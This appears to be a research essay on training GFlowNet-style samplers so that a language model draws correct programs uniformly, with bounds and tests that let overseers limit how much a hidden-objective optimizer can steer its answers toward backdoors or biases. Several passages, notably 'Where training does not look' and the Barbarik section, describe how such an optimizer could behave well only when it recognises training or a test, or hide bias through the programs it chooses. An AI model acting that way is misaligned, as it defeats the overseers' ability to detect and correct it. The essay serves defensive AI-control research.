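For a pass-or-fail check, the flow through an unfinished program is the number of correct programs that begin with that text. Suppose the next token determines the database. If three million correct programs continue with PostgreSQL and one million with MongoDB, a uniform sampler picks PostgreSQL 75% of the time. To sample exactly uniformly, a language model's next-token probabilities would need to match these proportions at every token.

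In principle, random guessing can estimate the flows. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (He, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) shows that when only one path leads to each answer, the average reward of a policy that picks every step at random gives the flow through a state, provided the final rewards are scaled by the number of options along the way. For programs, almost all random continuations fail, so a network would have to generalise from the rare successes.

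The single-path property applies to the whole token sequence a model writes, which often contains more than the answer people use, as when a model writes out its reasoning before giving a program. If the reward depends only on the program, different reasoning texts that lead to the same program are different paths to one answer. A program with a thousand acceptable lines of reasoning would come up a hundred times as often as one with ten. Coding agents that edit files in any order have the same problem, because many sequences of edits can produce identical files. In both cases, the training reward again needs a path correction. For reasoning, P_B would be a second model's estimate of how likely each line of reasoning is, given the finished program.

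Hu, Jain and colleagues adapted GFlowNet training to language models by adjusting a pretrained model's token probabilities. Their loss compares pairs of points in the same text, using the probability that the model would stop at each, so it doesn't need a separate estimate of Z. It needs a positive reward for every prefix of the text, though. This suits their main tasks, where the reward is a probability from a language model, better than it suits programs scored by a test suite, because nearly every half-written program fails the tests.

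### Staying close to a base model

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often subtract a penalty for moving away from a base model, the model as it was before this training. The objective is to maximise

E[r(y)] − β·KL(p‖p₀)

where p₀ is the base model's distribution and β is the strength of the penalty. The KL term contains an entropy payment, since −β·KL(p‖p₀) = β·H(p) + β·E[log p₀(y)]. The objective is therefore maximum-entropy learning with α = β and an extra reward of β·log p₀(y). Putting this reward into the exponential formula gives the best policy:

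p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

If all correct answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so the target distribution keeps their relative probabilities from the base model instead of making them uniform. With a hard check, sampling from the base model and discarding the wrong answers gives the same distribution.

Suppose the base model writes a wrong program 50% of the time and correct programs A, B, C and D 40%, 8%, 1.5% and 0.5% of the time. After a hard check, the targets are as follows.

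| Training objective | A | B | C | D | KL divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy payment only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 bits |
| Entropy payment and KL penalty of equal strength | 57% | 26% | 11% | 6% | 0.43 bits |
| KL penalty only | 80% | 16% | 3% | 1% | 1.10 bits |

If training combines a KL penalty of strength β with an entropy bonus of strength α, the target distribution includes the base model's probabilities raised to the power β/(α + β), which is a square root when the two strengths are equal. A developer can move gradually from base-weighted to uniform sampling by raising α relative to β, but any KL penalty preserves some of the base model's preferences. If program A contains a backdoor that the base model favoured, a model trained perfectly with only the KL penalty would return A 80% of the time.

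However, the base model makes it much easier to avoid wrong answers. It already writes correct programs half the time, so with rewards of 1 and 0, a penalty strength of about 0.22 is enough to make 99% of answers correct. Uniform sampling over 40-bit strings needed an α of about 0.054. The gap widens with length, because long random strings almost never form a working program, while a capable model may still write one.

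Developers can use a base model to find correct answers without making that model part of the target distribution. If the network can represent the ideal sampler, that sampler has zero trajectory-balance loss whichever paths are used for training, as long as every path has some chance of appearing. Hu, Jain and colleagues draw their training texts from the current model, a more random version of it and a store of earlier texts. Overseers could add programs from a trusted base model to such a mixture and still set the reward so that all correct programs are equally likely.

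## Can training bring such a sampler close enough to uniform?

Pfau and Irving expect that finding the policy with the greatest entropy will be intractable in most cases. They conclude that a safety argument has to rest on what training achieves rather than on the properties of that ideal policy. To keep a one-in-a-million backdoor rare, training would have to bring the sampler within about 0.0005 bits of uniform.

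### Finding answers and sampling them

A system can be good at finding correct answers and still have no efficient way to sample them evenly. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani (1986), in *Random Generation of Combinatorial Structures from a Uniform Distribution*, gave the example of cycles, which are closed routes through a network of one-way links that visit no node twice. Finding one is easy, but an efficient program that sampled them almost uniformly could also be used to find a cycle that visits every node, which is an NP-complete problem.

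The proof makes long cycles far outnumber short ones by replacing each link in the network with a row of forks, each with two branches that rejoin. With 30 forks in a row, a route can cross a link in 2³⁰ ways, or about a billion, so each extra link in a cycle multiplies its number of versions by a billion. A network of ten nodes has at most about 750,000 cycles that miss a node, before counting versions. If any cycle visits all ten nodes, versions of such cycles therefore make up more than 99.9% of the total, and a single uniform draw will almost certainly find one.

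The same paper proves that near-uniform sampling and approximate counting are equally hard for "self-reducible" problems, in which fixing one part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Writing a program that passes the tests is such a problem, since fixing the first line leaves the task of completing the program so that it passes. A sampler with rough counts of the correct programs that begin with each prefix can choose tokens in proportion to those counts, as a GFlowNet does with its flows. Conversely, one can use a near-uniform sampler of correct 40-bit programs to estimate how many there are. One draws samples, measures the share with the more common first bit, fixes that bit and repeats for the next. If each of the forty shares is accurate to 0.1%, the estimated total, which is the reciprocal of their product, is accurate to about 4%.

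A network that samples almost uniformly has therefore learned, in effect, to count correct completions. That can be infeasible in the worst case, but the theorem doesn't rule out success on the requests people actually make. Efficient near-uniform samplers also exist for some problems where exact counting is believed to be infeasible. Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda published one in 2004 for assigning each nurse a different shift that they can work.

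Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani also showed how to correct errors that build up over many steps. The sampler computes the probability that it would produce its answer, then rejects over-represented answers more often. Overseers could compute P(y), the probability that a language model writes program y, by multiplying its token probabilities. Suppose the model writes only correct programs, n correct programs exist, and overseers accept y with probability 1/(n·P(y)), or always if that exceeds 1. If they accept at least half of all draws, no program is more than twice as likely as under uniform sampling. The method requires a good estimate of n and a model that writes the program without reasoning first, because reasoning makes the program's total probability hard to compute.

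Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank (2000), in *Uniform Generation of NP-Witnesses Using an NP-Oracle*, showed that in general sampling is not much harder than search. Given an oracle that instantly determines whether any NP problem has a solution, an efficient randomised algorithm can sample exactly uniformly from the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. For the clinic's 2⁴⁰ programs, the algorithm could use a random hash function to sort them into 2³⁰ cells of about 1,024 programs each. If no cell holds more than 2,048, the algorithm picks a random cell, uses the oracle to list its programs, and picks a random number from 1 to 2,048. It returns the program with that number, or starts again if there is none, so every program has the same chance of being returned.

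The optimizer can't replace the oracle because, even if it is excellent at finding programs, it could leave out the ones that don't serve its objective, and there is generally no short proof that a list is complete. The theorem also describes a purpose-built algorithm, whereas training produces whatever network gradient descent reaches.

### From training loss to sampling error

The proof of correct sampling requires the balance losses to be zero on every path, which real training doesn't achieve. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves that the KL divergence from the target is at most the quantity that trajectory balance minimises. Two papers from 2026 give more detailed bounds.

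*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of answers. If the trajectory-balance loss is at most c² on every path, the total variation between the sampler and its target is at most 1 − exp(−2c). The same reasoning shows that no answer is more than exp(2c) times as likely as it should be. A loss of at most 0.12 on every path therefore limits this factor to 2. A loss of at most about 0.0001 limits it to 1.02, so if half of the correct programs contain a flaw, the sampler picks a flawed one at most 51% of the time.

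For losses that compare neighbouring steps, such as detailed balance, the exponent also grows with path length. With c = 0.001 and a 5,000-token program, the upper bound on total variation is 0.2% for trajectory balance but 99.995% for detailed balance.

Nobody can check every path, so Lei and colleagues also provide a statistical version. Suppose overseers test 10,000 paths from the sampler and 10,000 from the target distribution, and the loss never exceeds 0.0001. They can then be 95% confident that the total variation is at most about 2.1%. But to draw paths from the target, they would already need a uniform sampler. Overseers with a stock of known correct programs could use those instead, but the result would cover only the proportions within that stock. A total variation of 2.1% would also allow a backdoor found in one in a million correct programs to appear in about 2.1% of the sampled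 programs.

A tiny error, on the other hand, can produce a large loss. If a sampler gives one of the clinic's 2⁴⁰ programs a millionth of its proper probability and is otherwise accurate, the loss on that program is about 191, while the total variation is below one in a trillion. Such spikes in the loss make training unstable. Lei and colleagues reduce them by adding an artificial flow to both sides of the comparison, which makes the sampler somewhat less accurate.

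Hu and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, replace the worst path with an average. Let p be the sampler's distribution and u the target. They prove that

KL(p‖u) + KL(u‖p) ≤ c·√(2·C·L)

Here L is half the average squared error over the paths used in training. The factor c, which is unrelated to the c in the previous bound, is the sum over all paths of the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and the ideal one. For trajectory balance, it is at most 2. The coverage factor C is the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's share of that sum to its probability of appearing in training.

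The proof has three steps. First, the two distributions over answers can't diverge more than the two distributions over the paths that lead to them. Second, the log ratio of a path's probabilities under the two path distributions equals the path's balance error plus a constant from the sampler's wrong estimate of the total reward. Adding the two directions of the divergence cancels this constant, so the proof doesn't need the number of correct answers. Third, the remaining sum depends on errors where the two path distributions differ, and C converts this sum into an average over the paths used in training.

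For small losses, Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound. It implies that the two divergences between the path distributions add up to at least c². The proof shows that they add up to at most c·√(2CL). So c is at most √(2CL), and the sum is at most 2CL. The table gives both limits for an average loss of 0.0001.

| Coverage factor | Limit from Hu and colleagues, with c = 2 | Limit after using Pinsker's inequality |
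|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect coverage) | 0.03 nats | 0.0002 nats |
| 100 | 0.28 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 10,000 | 2.8 nats | 2 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 28 nats | 200 nats |

With perfect coverage, the tighter limit is about 0.0003 bits, which is small enough for the one-in-a-million backdoor. With a coverage factor of a million, both limits are useless. Even the smaller one, 28 nats (about 41 bits), would allow a sampler that returned the same one of the clinic's 2⁴⁰ programs nine times out of ten and otherwise sampled uniformly, since its total divergence would be 39 bits.

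The theorem also requires every answer to have a positive reward, so wrong programs must get a small one. If overseers then discard the wrong programs, the divergence among the correct ones can grow by a factor of up to the average number of draws per correct program. At 1,050 draws per correct program, a divergence of 0.0002 nats could become 0.2 nats.

### Which paths training should use

Suppose a sampler returns a backdoored program 1% of the time, although only one correct program in a million has a backdoor. If training draws its paths evenly from all correct programs, almost none of them lead to a backdoored program, so the average loss is only about 0.00009. The coverage factor is 500,000. If training uses the sampler's own programs, one in a hundred has a backdoor, the average loss is about 0.42, and the coverage factor is 50. Training on the sampler's own programs therefore exposes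 the error far more clearly.

It has the opposite weakness when answers are missing. Suppose half of the correct programs use MongoDB, and a sampler draws uniformly from that half, so each MongoDB program is twice as likely as it should be. If the sampler's estimate of the total number of correct programs is half the true number, the two errors cancel, and the loss is exactly zero on every program it writes. Training never includes a PostgreSQL program that would reveal the problem, so the coverage factor stays infinite and the sampler keeps full control over the choice of database.

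Taking half of the paths from the sampler and half from an even selection of correct programs would expose both errors. But training is supposed to produce that even selection, so developers have to approximate it with random exploration, stored examples or programs from other models.

### Errors that gradients cannot see

Gradient descent stops making progress when no small change to the network's parameters reduces the loss. Hu and colleagues divide the sampler's error into a part that such changes can reduce and a residual that they can't. The residual has no effect on the gradient. If ε is its greatest size, and g is the size of the gradient, the two divergences add up to at most

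c·(√C·ε + (M/λ)·g)

M measures how strongly the errors respond to the parameters, and λ is larger when training has no nearly flat directions. The first term remains even when the gradient reaches zero.

Suppose half of the correct programs that use one date package run on MongoDB, but only a quarter of those that use another package do. If a network must give MongoDB the same probability in both cases, the best it can reach is a compromise where the gradient is zero but the sampler is still wrong for both packages. A table with a separate adjustable number for every choice avoids this error, but a table for all 40-bit strings would need about a trillion entries.

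In some GFlowNets, the network's design creates a residual. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) studies samplers that use graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring nodes. These samplers can approximate any distribution over trees, but they cannot distinguish between some other graphs, so they can never learn certain simple tasks correctly. Letting the sampler examine the graph that each possible step would produce removes some of these failures. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) instead attaches random numbers to the nodes. It proves that a suitable network can then get as close as desired to any target distribution with high probability, but it does not prove that training will find such a network.

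### How fast training converges

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how quickly training approaches the residual. After T steps with a suitable schedule, the expected loss is at most a constant times (ε² + 1/T), and the expected sum of the divergences is at most a constant times (ε + 1/√T). If the residual is negligible, dividing the limit on the divergences by ten takes a hundred times as many steps. For trajectory balance, dividing the tighter limit of 2CL by ten takes only ten times as many.

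These rates hold only under demanding assumptions. The loss must change smoothly with the parameters, the gradient estimates must be right on average and not too noisy, and both the coverage factor and the flatness of the loss must stay within fixed bounds throughout training. If training uses paths from the sampler itself, each update changes which paths appear next, and that shift must not undo more progress than the update made. If developers train the backward policy separately, its changes must shrink at least as fast as 1/t^1.5, where t is the step number, to preserve the rate. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that coverage, flatness and these shifts need further verification in practice, especially with neural networks. The constants are also unknown, so developers can't use the theorem to calculate how many steps will bring a sampler within 0.0005 bits.

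The earlier *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) measured how flat the loss becomes rather than how accurate the sampler is, and used losses that differ from those common in practice. It also found that coverage is crucial, because the number of training paths needed grows in proportion to the largest ratio between a path's target probability and its probability of appearing in training. Another of Yu's bounds grows with the number of states times the length of the longest path. The clinic's 40-bit programs have about 2.2 trillion states, counting every unfinished text. No training run can visit them all, so any practical guarantee depends on how well the network generalises from the few paths it was trained on.

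### Where training does not look

The convergence theorems assume a passive learner, whose errors come from noise, limited capacity or missing examples, and that more training in the right places removes those errors. But an optimizer with a hidden objective might recognise when it is being trained and sample uniformly only then.

Such behaviour is consistent with the bound, because coverage has to extend to requests as well as answers. If the sampler favours MongoDB only for requests that never occur in training, the training loss can be zero while the coverage factor is infinite. Rare triggers are almost as hard to catch. If the bias affects one request in a million, a training set of 100,000 randomly chosen requests has only about a 10% chance of including an affected request, and a single example would have little effect on the average loss.

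Overseers can make training and deployment harder for the optimizer to tell apart by continuing to train it on a random sample of real requests. If the optimizer can't predict which requests will be used, any bias in its everyday work appears in training at the same rate. Training corrects the bias only after a biased answer has been given, so this method suits the low-stakes tasks that Pfau and Irving have in mind.

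The optimizer can also hide a bias through its choice of which programs to write. This is why the sampler that never uses PostgreSQL has zero loss, whether it avoids PostgreSQL by accident or on purpose. Training on programs from a trusted source would break the pattern but wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on paths from other sources, although the rewards they implicitly learn are more robust. Trusted programs also can't cover options their authors never thought of, and a more capable optimizer may know many of these.

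### Experiments on small answer sets

Researchers can measure sampling error directly when a task has few enough answers to list. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) built five tasks for which they could calculate the average reward under perfect reward-proportional sampling. Two used laboratory measurements of how strongly short DNA strings bind to the proteins SIX6 and PHO4. Two others, QM9 and sEH, used a model to predict rewards for small molecules. The fifth gave a high reward to bags of 13 letters that contained seven or more copies of one letter. The table gives the results for plain trajectory balance.

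| Task | Possible objects | Average reward compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 58,765 | Reached the target after about 8,400 rounds |
| SIX6 | 65,536 | 98.0% |
| PHO4 | 1,048,576 | 78.3% |
| sEH | 34,012,224 | Reached the target after about 45,800 rounds |
| Letter bags | about 100 billion | Reached the target after about 13,800 rounds |

Task size alone did not explain the failures. On SIX6, the sampler drew 800,000 strings in training, more than 12 times the number that exist, and still fell short. The samplers chose low-reward objects too often because an untrained network spreads its choices widely and training was slow to suppress the bad ones. Shen and colleagues tried replaying high-reward examples, giving the network the result of each possible step, and assigning more credit to parts that high-reward objects share. Together, the three changes reached the SIX6 target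 in about 4,600 rounds, but the best result on PHO4 was only 80.2%.

When a hard check can discard bad answers, oversampling them matters less than favouring some good answers over others. The average reward doesn't reveal that favouritism. If every correct program earns 1 point, a sampler that always picks a correct program using MongoDB matches the target average exactly. Shen and colleagues point out that a sampler can have the right average reward and the wrong probability for every object.

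da Silva and colleagues measured total variation instead. They first proved that an error matters more when more probability flows through it. Suppose a sampler makes a series of two-way choices among equally rewarded answers, and someone adds 10% to the total flow by sending extra flow into one branch of the first choice. The total variation is about 4.5% if the extra flow spreads evenly over the answers below, and about 9% if it all goes to one answer. The same relative error in the last of forty choices would affect only two of the clinic's trillion programs. For an optimizer that wants to steer the result, early decisions such as the choice of database are therefore the most valuable, and overseers need the greatest accuracy there.

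They then compared several losses on four tasks. A version of detailed balance that adjusts the weight of each step learned faster than the standard version when building sets and evolutionary trees, and about as fast on sequences and a grid. In runs of up to 30,000 paths, the total variation was mostly between 0.4 and 0.8 for sequences and mostly between 0.05 and 0.1 for sets. These runs compared learning speed rather than the best achievable accuracy. Still, ensuring that a flaw found in half of the correct programs appears in at most 51% of samples requires a total variation of about 0.01. GPT-J came close enough when picking random numbers, but that task had only 101 correct answers, and training could try them all.

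Work in 2026 has focused on finding the answers a sampler misses. Developers usually add exploration by taking an occasional random step, which gives every path some chance of appearing in training, but that chance can be negligible. If a correct program requires 20 binary choices that the sampler never makes on its own, and 5% of its steps are random, that program will appear on average in fewer than one in 10³² training paths.

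Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, train a second sampler to look for answers the first one neglects. Multiplying the first sampler's probability for an answer by its estimate of the total reward gives the reward its behaviour implies for that answer. If this is at least a set fraction α of the true reward, the answer counts as covered. A new loss, divergent trajectory balance, trains the second sampler to avoid covered answers and to sample the rest in proportion to a power of their reward. The first sampler then learns from the paths of both. At the ideal solution, the first sampler samples answers exactly in proportion to their reward, and if α is at most 1, no uncovered answers remain for the second to find.

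On a small grid and two random-walk tasks, this method came closer to the target distribution than random exploration and two other learned explorers. In a search among about 10¹³ short proteins, it found roughly ten times as many distinct candidates with a predicted antimicrobial effect, but that result doesn't measure how evenly it samples them. With α at 0.2, which Dall'Antonia and colleagues used in several experiments, the second sampler ignores any answer that already has at least a fifth of its target probability. It could lead a sampler that never uses PostgreSQL to try it, but it wouldn't itself correct a split of 60% to 40%.

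Finding more good answers can conflict with sampling them evenly. In *Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives*, Chen, Drapeau and colleagues (2026) change the relative weight of the forward and backward policies in the balance losses and find up to ten times as many high-reward answers. They warn that with unequal weights the sampler may no longer draw answers in proportion to their rewards. In trajectory balance, a forward weight of 0.4 and a backward weight of 0.6 multiply an answer's target probability by 1.5 for every step in its construction, so a program with ten extra steps becomes about 58 times as likely. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues use unequal weights early in training and gradually make them equal.

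## Can an outsider measure how far a sampler is from uniform?

The divergence from uniform is log₂ n − H(p), so to estimate it, overseers need the sampler's entropy H(p) and the number n of correct answers. The entropy is easier to estimate. If a language model writes programs without reasoning first, overseers can compute each program's probability p(y) and average −log₂ p(y) over many draws. For a sampler about 0.0005 bits from uniform, with small errors on many programs, −log₂ p(y) typically varies by about 0.04 bits, so a million draws would give the average to within about 0.00004 bits.

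Any error in log₂ n produces an equal error in the estimated divergence. To confirm a divergence of 0.0005 bits, overseers would have to know n to within about 0.035%. For free-form programs, they rarely know even its order of magnitude.

### A sampler that misses half of the answers

A sampler that draws uniformly from only the MongoDB half of the clinic's 2⁴⁰ correct programs can still have zero training loss. Other measurements on its own draws don't reveal the missing half either.

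| Measured on the sampler's own draws | Uniform on all 2⁴⁰ programs | Uniform on the MongoDB half |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each program drawn | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻³⁹ |
| Entropy | 40 bits | 39 bits |
| Estimated number of correct programs | 2⁴⁰ | 2³⁹ |
| Variation in the weights 1/p(y) | None | None |
| Trajectory-balance loss | 0 | 0 |
| **True divergence from uniform** | **0 bits** | **1 bit** |

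A perfect sampler would produce every measurement in the last column if only 2³⁹ correct programs existed. If overseers knew n, one draw would reveal the fault, because the drawn program's probability would be 2/n instead of 1/n.

The usual way to estimate n from a sampler's draws is to average the importance weights 1/p(y) of the correct ones. The expected value of this average is

Σ p(y)·(1/p(y)) = the number of correct answers with p(y) > 0

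because each answer the sampler can produce contributes exactly 1. Answers that it never produces contribute nothing, so the expected value can fall short of n but never exceed it. Averaging the logarithms of the weights gives H(p), which is also at most log₂ n. It falls short by exactly the divergence that overseers want to measure.

Giving every answer some probability corrects the expected value but helps little in practice. Suppose the sampler uses PostgreSQL once in a billion draws. Each PostgreSQL program then has a weight about a billion times that of a MongoDB program, and the expected value is 2⁴⁰, which is correct. But a million draws have a 99.9% chance of containing no PostgreSQL program, and the estimate is then 2³⁹. Large overestimates are unlikely. The weights are never negative, so by Markov's inequality the estimate has at most a one in ten chance of being ten times too high.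 In practice, then, a sampler's own draws give only a lower bound on n.

### What independent answers add

Overseers can do much better if they also have programs that someone else has drawn uniformly from the correct set. They run the tested model on these programs and record the probability it gives to each. Let E_u be the average over the independent programs and E_p the average over the sampler's own. Then

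E_u[−log₂ p(y)] − E_p[−log₂ p(y)] = KL(u‖p) + KL(p‖u)

The unknown n cancels. If the sampler never uses PostgreSQL, half the independent programs have probability zero, so the sum is infinite. If it uses PostgreSQL once in a billion draws, the sum is about 15 bits.

If 300 independent programs all have a positive probability under the sampler, overseers can be 95% confident that it misses at most 1% of the correct set. Missing 1% allows about 0.015 bits of selection power. Lowering that to 0.0005 bits takes about 8,600 programs.

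Without a uniform sampler, overseers would have to test a model against programs written by human programmers or other models. If the tested model gives almost no probability to any of a hundred correct programs that use PostgreSQL, it is neglecting some correct solutions. But if those programmers and models also favour MongoDB, overseers won't detect the tested model's bias towards it from this comparison.

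### Testing from samples alone

A customer who rents a model may see only its answers, without their probabilities, but can still count repeats. Two uniform draws from N answers match with probability 1/N, which doubles to 2/N if the draws come from only half of those answers. For N = 2⁴⁰, about eight million draws should produce 32 matching pairs if the sampler is uniform over all the answers and 64 if it is uniform over only half. The customer again needs to know N, because a uniform sampler over 2³⁹ answers would also produce 64.

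The number of draws needed grows with the square root of N. Let ε be the sum over all answers of the absolute difference between the sampler's probability and 1/N. A sampler that picks uniformly from only half the answers has ε = 1. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) traces the collision test to Goldreich and Ron, whose analysis required on the order of √N/ε⁴ draws. In 2008 Paninski proposed counting the answers that appear exactly once. According to *As Easy as ABC* (2021), Paninski proved that this takes on the order of √N/ε² draws when ε is not too small, and that no test can do fundamentally better. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) showed that the collision test also needs only on the order of √N/ε² draws.

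For N = 2¹⁰⁰, √N is 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Ignoring constant factors, detecting that a sampler never returns half of the correct programs would take 36 years at a million programs a second. A sampler that uses MongoDB 55% of the time instead of 50% has ε = 0.1, and detecting it would take 3,600 years at the same rate.

Overseers need far fewer samples to check a feature they already suspect. If they know that half of the correct programs use MongoDB, 10,000 draws are plenty to tell 55% from 50%. The astronomical sample sizes are needed to rule out a bias towards any set of answers, including sets that only the optimizer could identify.

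### Making the sampler choose between two answers

The number of samples a tester needs no longer depends on N if the tester can make the sampler choose from a smaller set. *On Testing of Uniform Samplers* (Chakraborty and Meel, 2019) uses this idea in Barbarik, a tester for programs that sample solutions of Boolean formulas, which are sets of constraints on true-or-false variables. Barbarik takes one solution from the tested sampler and one from a trusted uniform sampler, then makes the tested sampler choose between the two many times. A uniform sampler picks each about half the time. If the trusted sampler supplied a PostgreSQL solution, a sampler that never uses PostgreSQL would pick the other solution every time, revealing its bias.

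Barbarik restricts the choice by adding variables and constraints to the formula until only the two solutions remain, each with the same number of ways to fill in the new variables. The altered formula keeps a structure similar to the original. Chakraborty and Meel tested three samplers on 101 formulas with up to 2⁹⁰ solutions. Barbarik rejected QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler on every formula after at most 250 samples. It accepted UniGen2 on every formula after about 1.73 million samples each.

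However, acceptance is only weak evidence that a sampler is close to uniform. With the settings in that experiment, Barbarik was guaranteed to reject only samplers with ε of at least 0.9. If half of the solutions used MongoDB, a sampler that picked a MongoDB solution 94% of the time would fall below that threshold. Barbarik was also guaranteed to accept samplers that kept every probability within 60% of uniform. The number of samples needed is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the gap between the two thresholds, so narrowing the gap from 0.3 to 0.01 would take about 810,000 times as many samples.

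The guarantee of rejection also depends on what Chakraborty and Meel call the "non-adversarial sampler assumption": the sampler must choose between the two solutions of the altered formula in the same proportion as it would produce them for the original. An optimizer that recognised the altered formula could choose between them with equal probability and remain biased on other formulas. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) extends the test to weighted targets, such as reward-proportional sampling, under the same kind of assumption.

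With a language model, overseers can avoid this assumption by reading the two programs' probabilities under the original request. If one is twice as likely as the other, overseers can tell, without asking the model to choose, that it would pick that program two times in three. They still need a trusted source for the second program.

*Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) covers samplers that set variables one at a time, much as a language model writes one token at a time. Its tester compares such a sampler with a known one, using a number of samples that grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. This grows far more slowly than √N, which doubles with every two extra bits.

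### Samplers tuned to pass a test

In *Designing Samplers is Easy*, Golia, Soos and colleagues (2021) used Barbarik to develop a sampler called CMSGen. They started from a program that searches for a single solution, randomised its choices and adjusted its settings until Barbarik accepted it. CMSGen passed on all 50 test formulas and ran much faster than samplers with proofs of uniformity.

A year later, Soos, Golia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Quantitative Testing of Samplers* that CMSGen wasn't uniform. They suspected that it would favour solutions that are easy to find, because it restarts its search after 100 dead ends. Their new tester, ScalBarbarik, therefore makes one of the two solutions harder to find by attaching a puzzle based on SHA-1, a cryptographic function. More rounds of SHA-1 make the puzzle harder.

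| Rounds of SHA-1 | Formulas on which CMSGen passed | Formulas on which UniGen3 passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 11 | 41 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 12 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| 13 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

When Soos and colleagues let CMSGen run into 500 dead ends before restarting, it still passed on 36 formulas at 18 rounds, but it was slower and failed on all 50 at 22 rounds. CMSGen had no hidden objective, but its developers had tuned it against one test, and it kept a bias that the test didn't measure. Training a capable optimizer against a fixed test of uniformity could have the same result.

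The trusted reference sampler may not be uniform itself. The experiments with Barbarik and ScalBarbarik both relied on SPUR, a sampler with a theoretical guarantee of uniformity. In *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025), Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues ran five statistical tests on seven samplers, including SPUR, and concluded that only UniGen3 was uniform. They point out that software can have bugs even when the algorithm it implements has been proven correct.

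Zeyen and colleagues recommend using several tests because each checks only one property. For example, a bit source that strictly alternates between 0 and 1 passes a test that compares the numbers of zeros and ones. The most direct test, Pearson's chi-squared, compares how often each answer appears, but it needs at least five draws per possible answer. That is about 131,000 draws for JHipster, a web application generator with 26,256 valid configurations, and about 5.5 trillion for the clinic's 2⁴⁰ programs.

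### Counting the correct set

For some correct sets, software can estimate the missing n. ApproxMC, the leading approximate counter for Boolean formulas, uses random hash functions to divide the solutions into cells. It counts the solutions in one random cell exactly and multiplies the result by the number of cells. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (2025) describes the guarantee as probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning the estimate is very likely to be within a chosen factor of the true count. *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) extends the method to formulas with richer data types and takes the median of repeated estimates to make a bad result unlikely.

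A count within 20% of the truth would show that the sampler misses half the solutions, since its own estimate is 50% too low. Confirming a divergence of 0.0005 bits is much harder because the count must be accurate to 0.035%. The number of solutions in a random cell varies by about the square root of its average, so that accuracy needs cells of at least eight million solutions, and the software would have to find them all.

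UniGen uses the same kind of cells to draw samples that are provably almost uniform. According to Golia and colleagues, UniGen3 can handle some problems with hundreds of thousands of variables but is too slow for some real ones. The classic scheme of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani would run out of time on 544 of 562 benchmark formulas, while Delannoy and Meel's (2022) scheme in *On Almost-Uniform Generation of SAT Solutions* can handle all 562. ApproxMC6, the counter in *Rounding meets approximate model counting* (Yang and Meel, 2025), runs four times as fast as ApproxMC and solves 204 more of 1,890 benchmark problems.

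These tools need a formula that defines the correct set. Engineers could write one for the clinic's forty choices if they knew which combinations work, much as JHipster's developers know which of its 45 features are compatible. For free-form code, the formula would have to describe how every possible program behaves on the tests, and it would soon be too large for the tools to handle. Where UniGen works, overseers could have it draw the answer instead of the optimizer. It is mainly useful here for practice tasks, where overseers can compare a trained sampler with a trustworthy one.

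### Diagnostics for GFlowNets

GFlowNet researchers face the same problem when a task has too many answers to list. They have often judged samplers by average reward or by how many high-reward objects they find. Da Silva and colleagues showed that these measures can be misleading. They trained two modified GFlowNets whose losses did not tie the final flow to the reward, so even perfect training would give the wrong distribution. Both got a perfect score on a common measure based on average reward when generating sets and bags. An ordinary GFlowNet that sampled much more accurately scored 94% on sets and 81% on bags.

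Some studies instead check whether objects with higher rewards have higher probabilities. Shen and colleagues object that this correlation can be perfect even when the probabilities are far from the target. With a pass-or-fail check, the correlation is undefined among correct answers because they all have the same reward.

As an alternative, da Silva and colleagues proposed flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS). It takes a small batch of answers, rescales the sampler's probabilities so that they add up to 1 within the batch, and does the same with the rewards. FCS is the total variation between the two, averaged over many batches. If a batch holds two equally good programs and the sampler is twice as likely to produce one as the other, the rescaled probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1/2 each, and the total variation is 1/6. Computing FCS doesn't require knowing n, because n cancels within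 each batch.

On tasks small enough to compute the true total variation, FCS ranked samplers similarly, with rank correlations of 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences. FCS was up to a thousand times faster to compute. *Signal from Structure* (2026) has since used it to compare training methods, including on graphs where the target is nearly uniform.

FCS is zero only for a perfect sampler, provided that every possible batch has some chance of coming up. If the batches come from a sampler that never uses PostgreSQL, they contain only MongoDB programs, all equally likely, and FCS is zero. da Silva and colleagues also prove a PAC bound for FCS. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total variation is at most

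(average over m batches) + (n/2b)·(largest error on any batch) + √(2·ln(1/δ)/m)

where b is the batch size and the error on a batch is the difference between its total probability under the sampler and under the target. With 60,000 batches and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.01. For the missing half, the average over batches is zero and the middle term is 0.5, which is exactly the true total variation. The bound is correct, but the entire error is in a term that overseers can't measure without knowing n and searching all batches.

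UK AISI lists evaluating GFlowNets as an open subproblem and says that nobody knows how to measure their fit efficiently, because the ideal distribution is hard to sample from. *Generative Flow Networks* likewise notes that exact comparison is possible only for small graphs, and calls robust evaluation an open problem in learning the structure of causal models.

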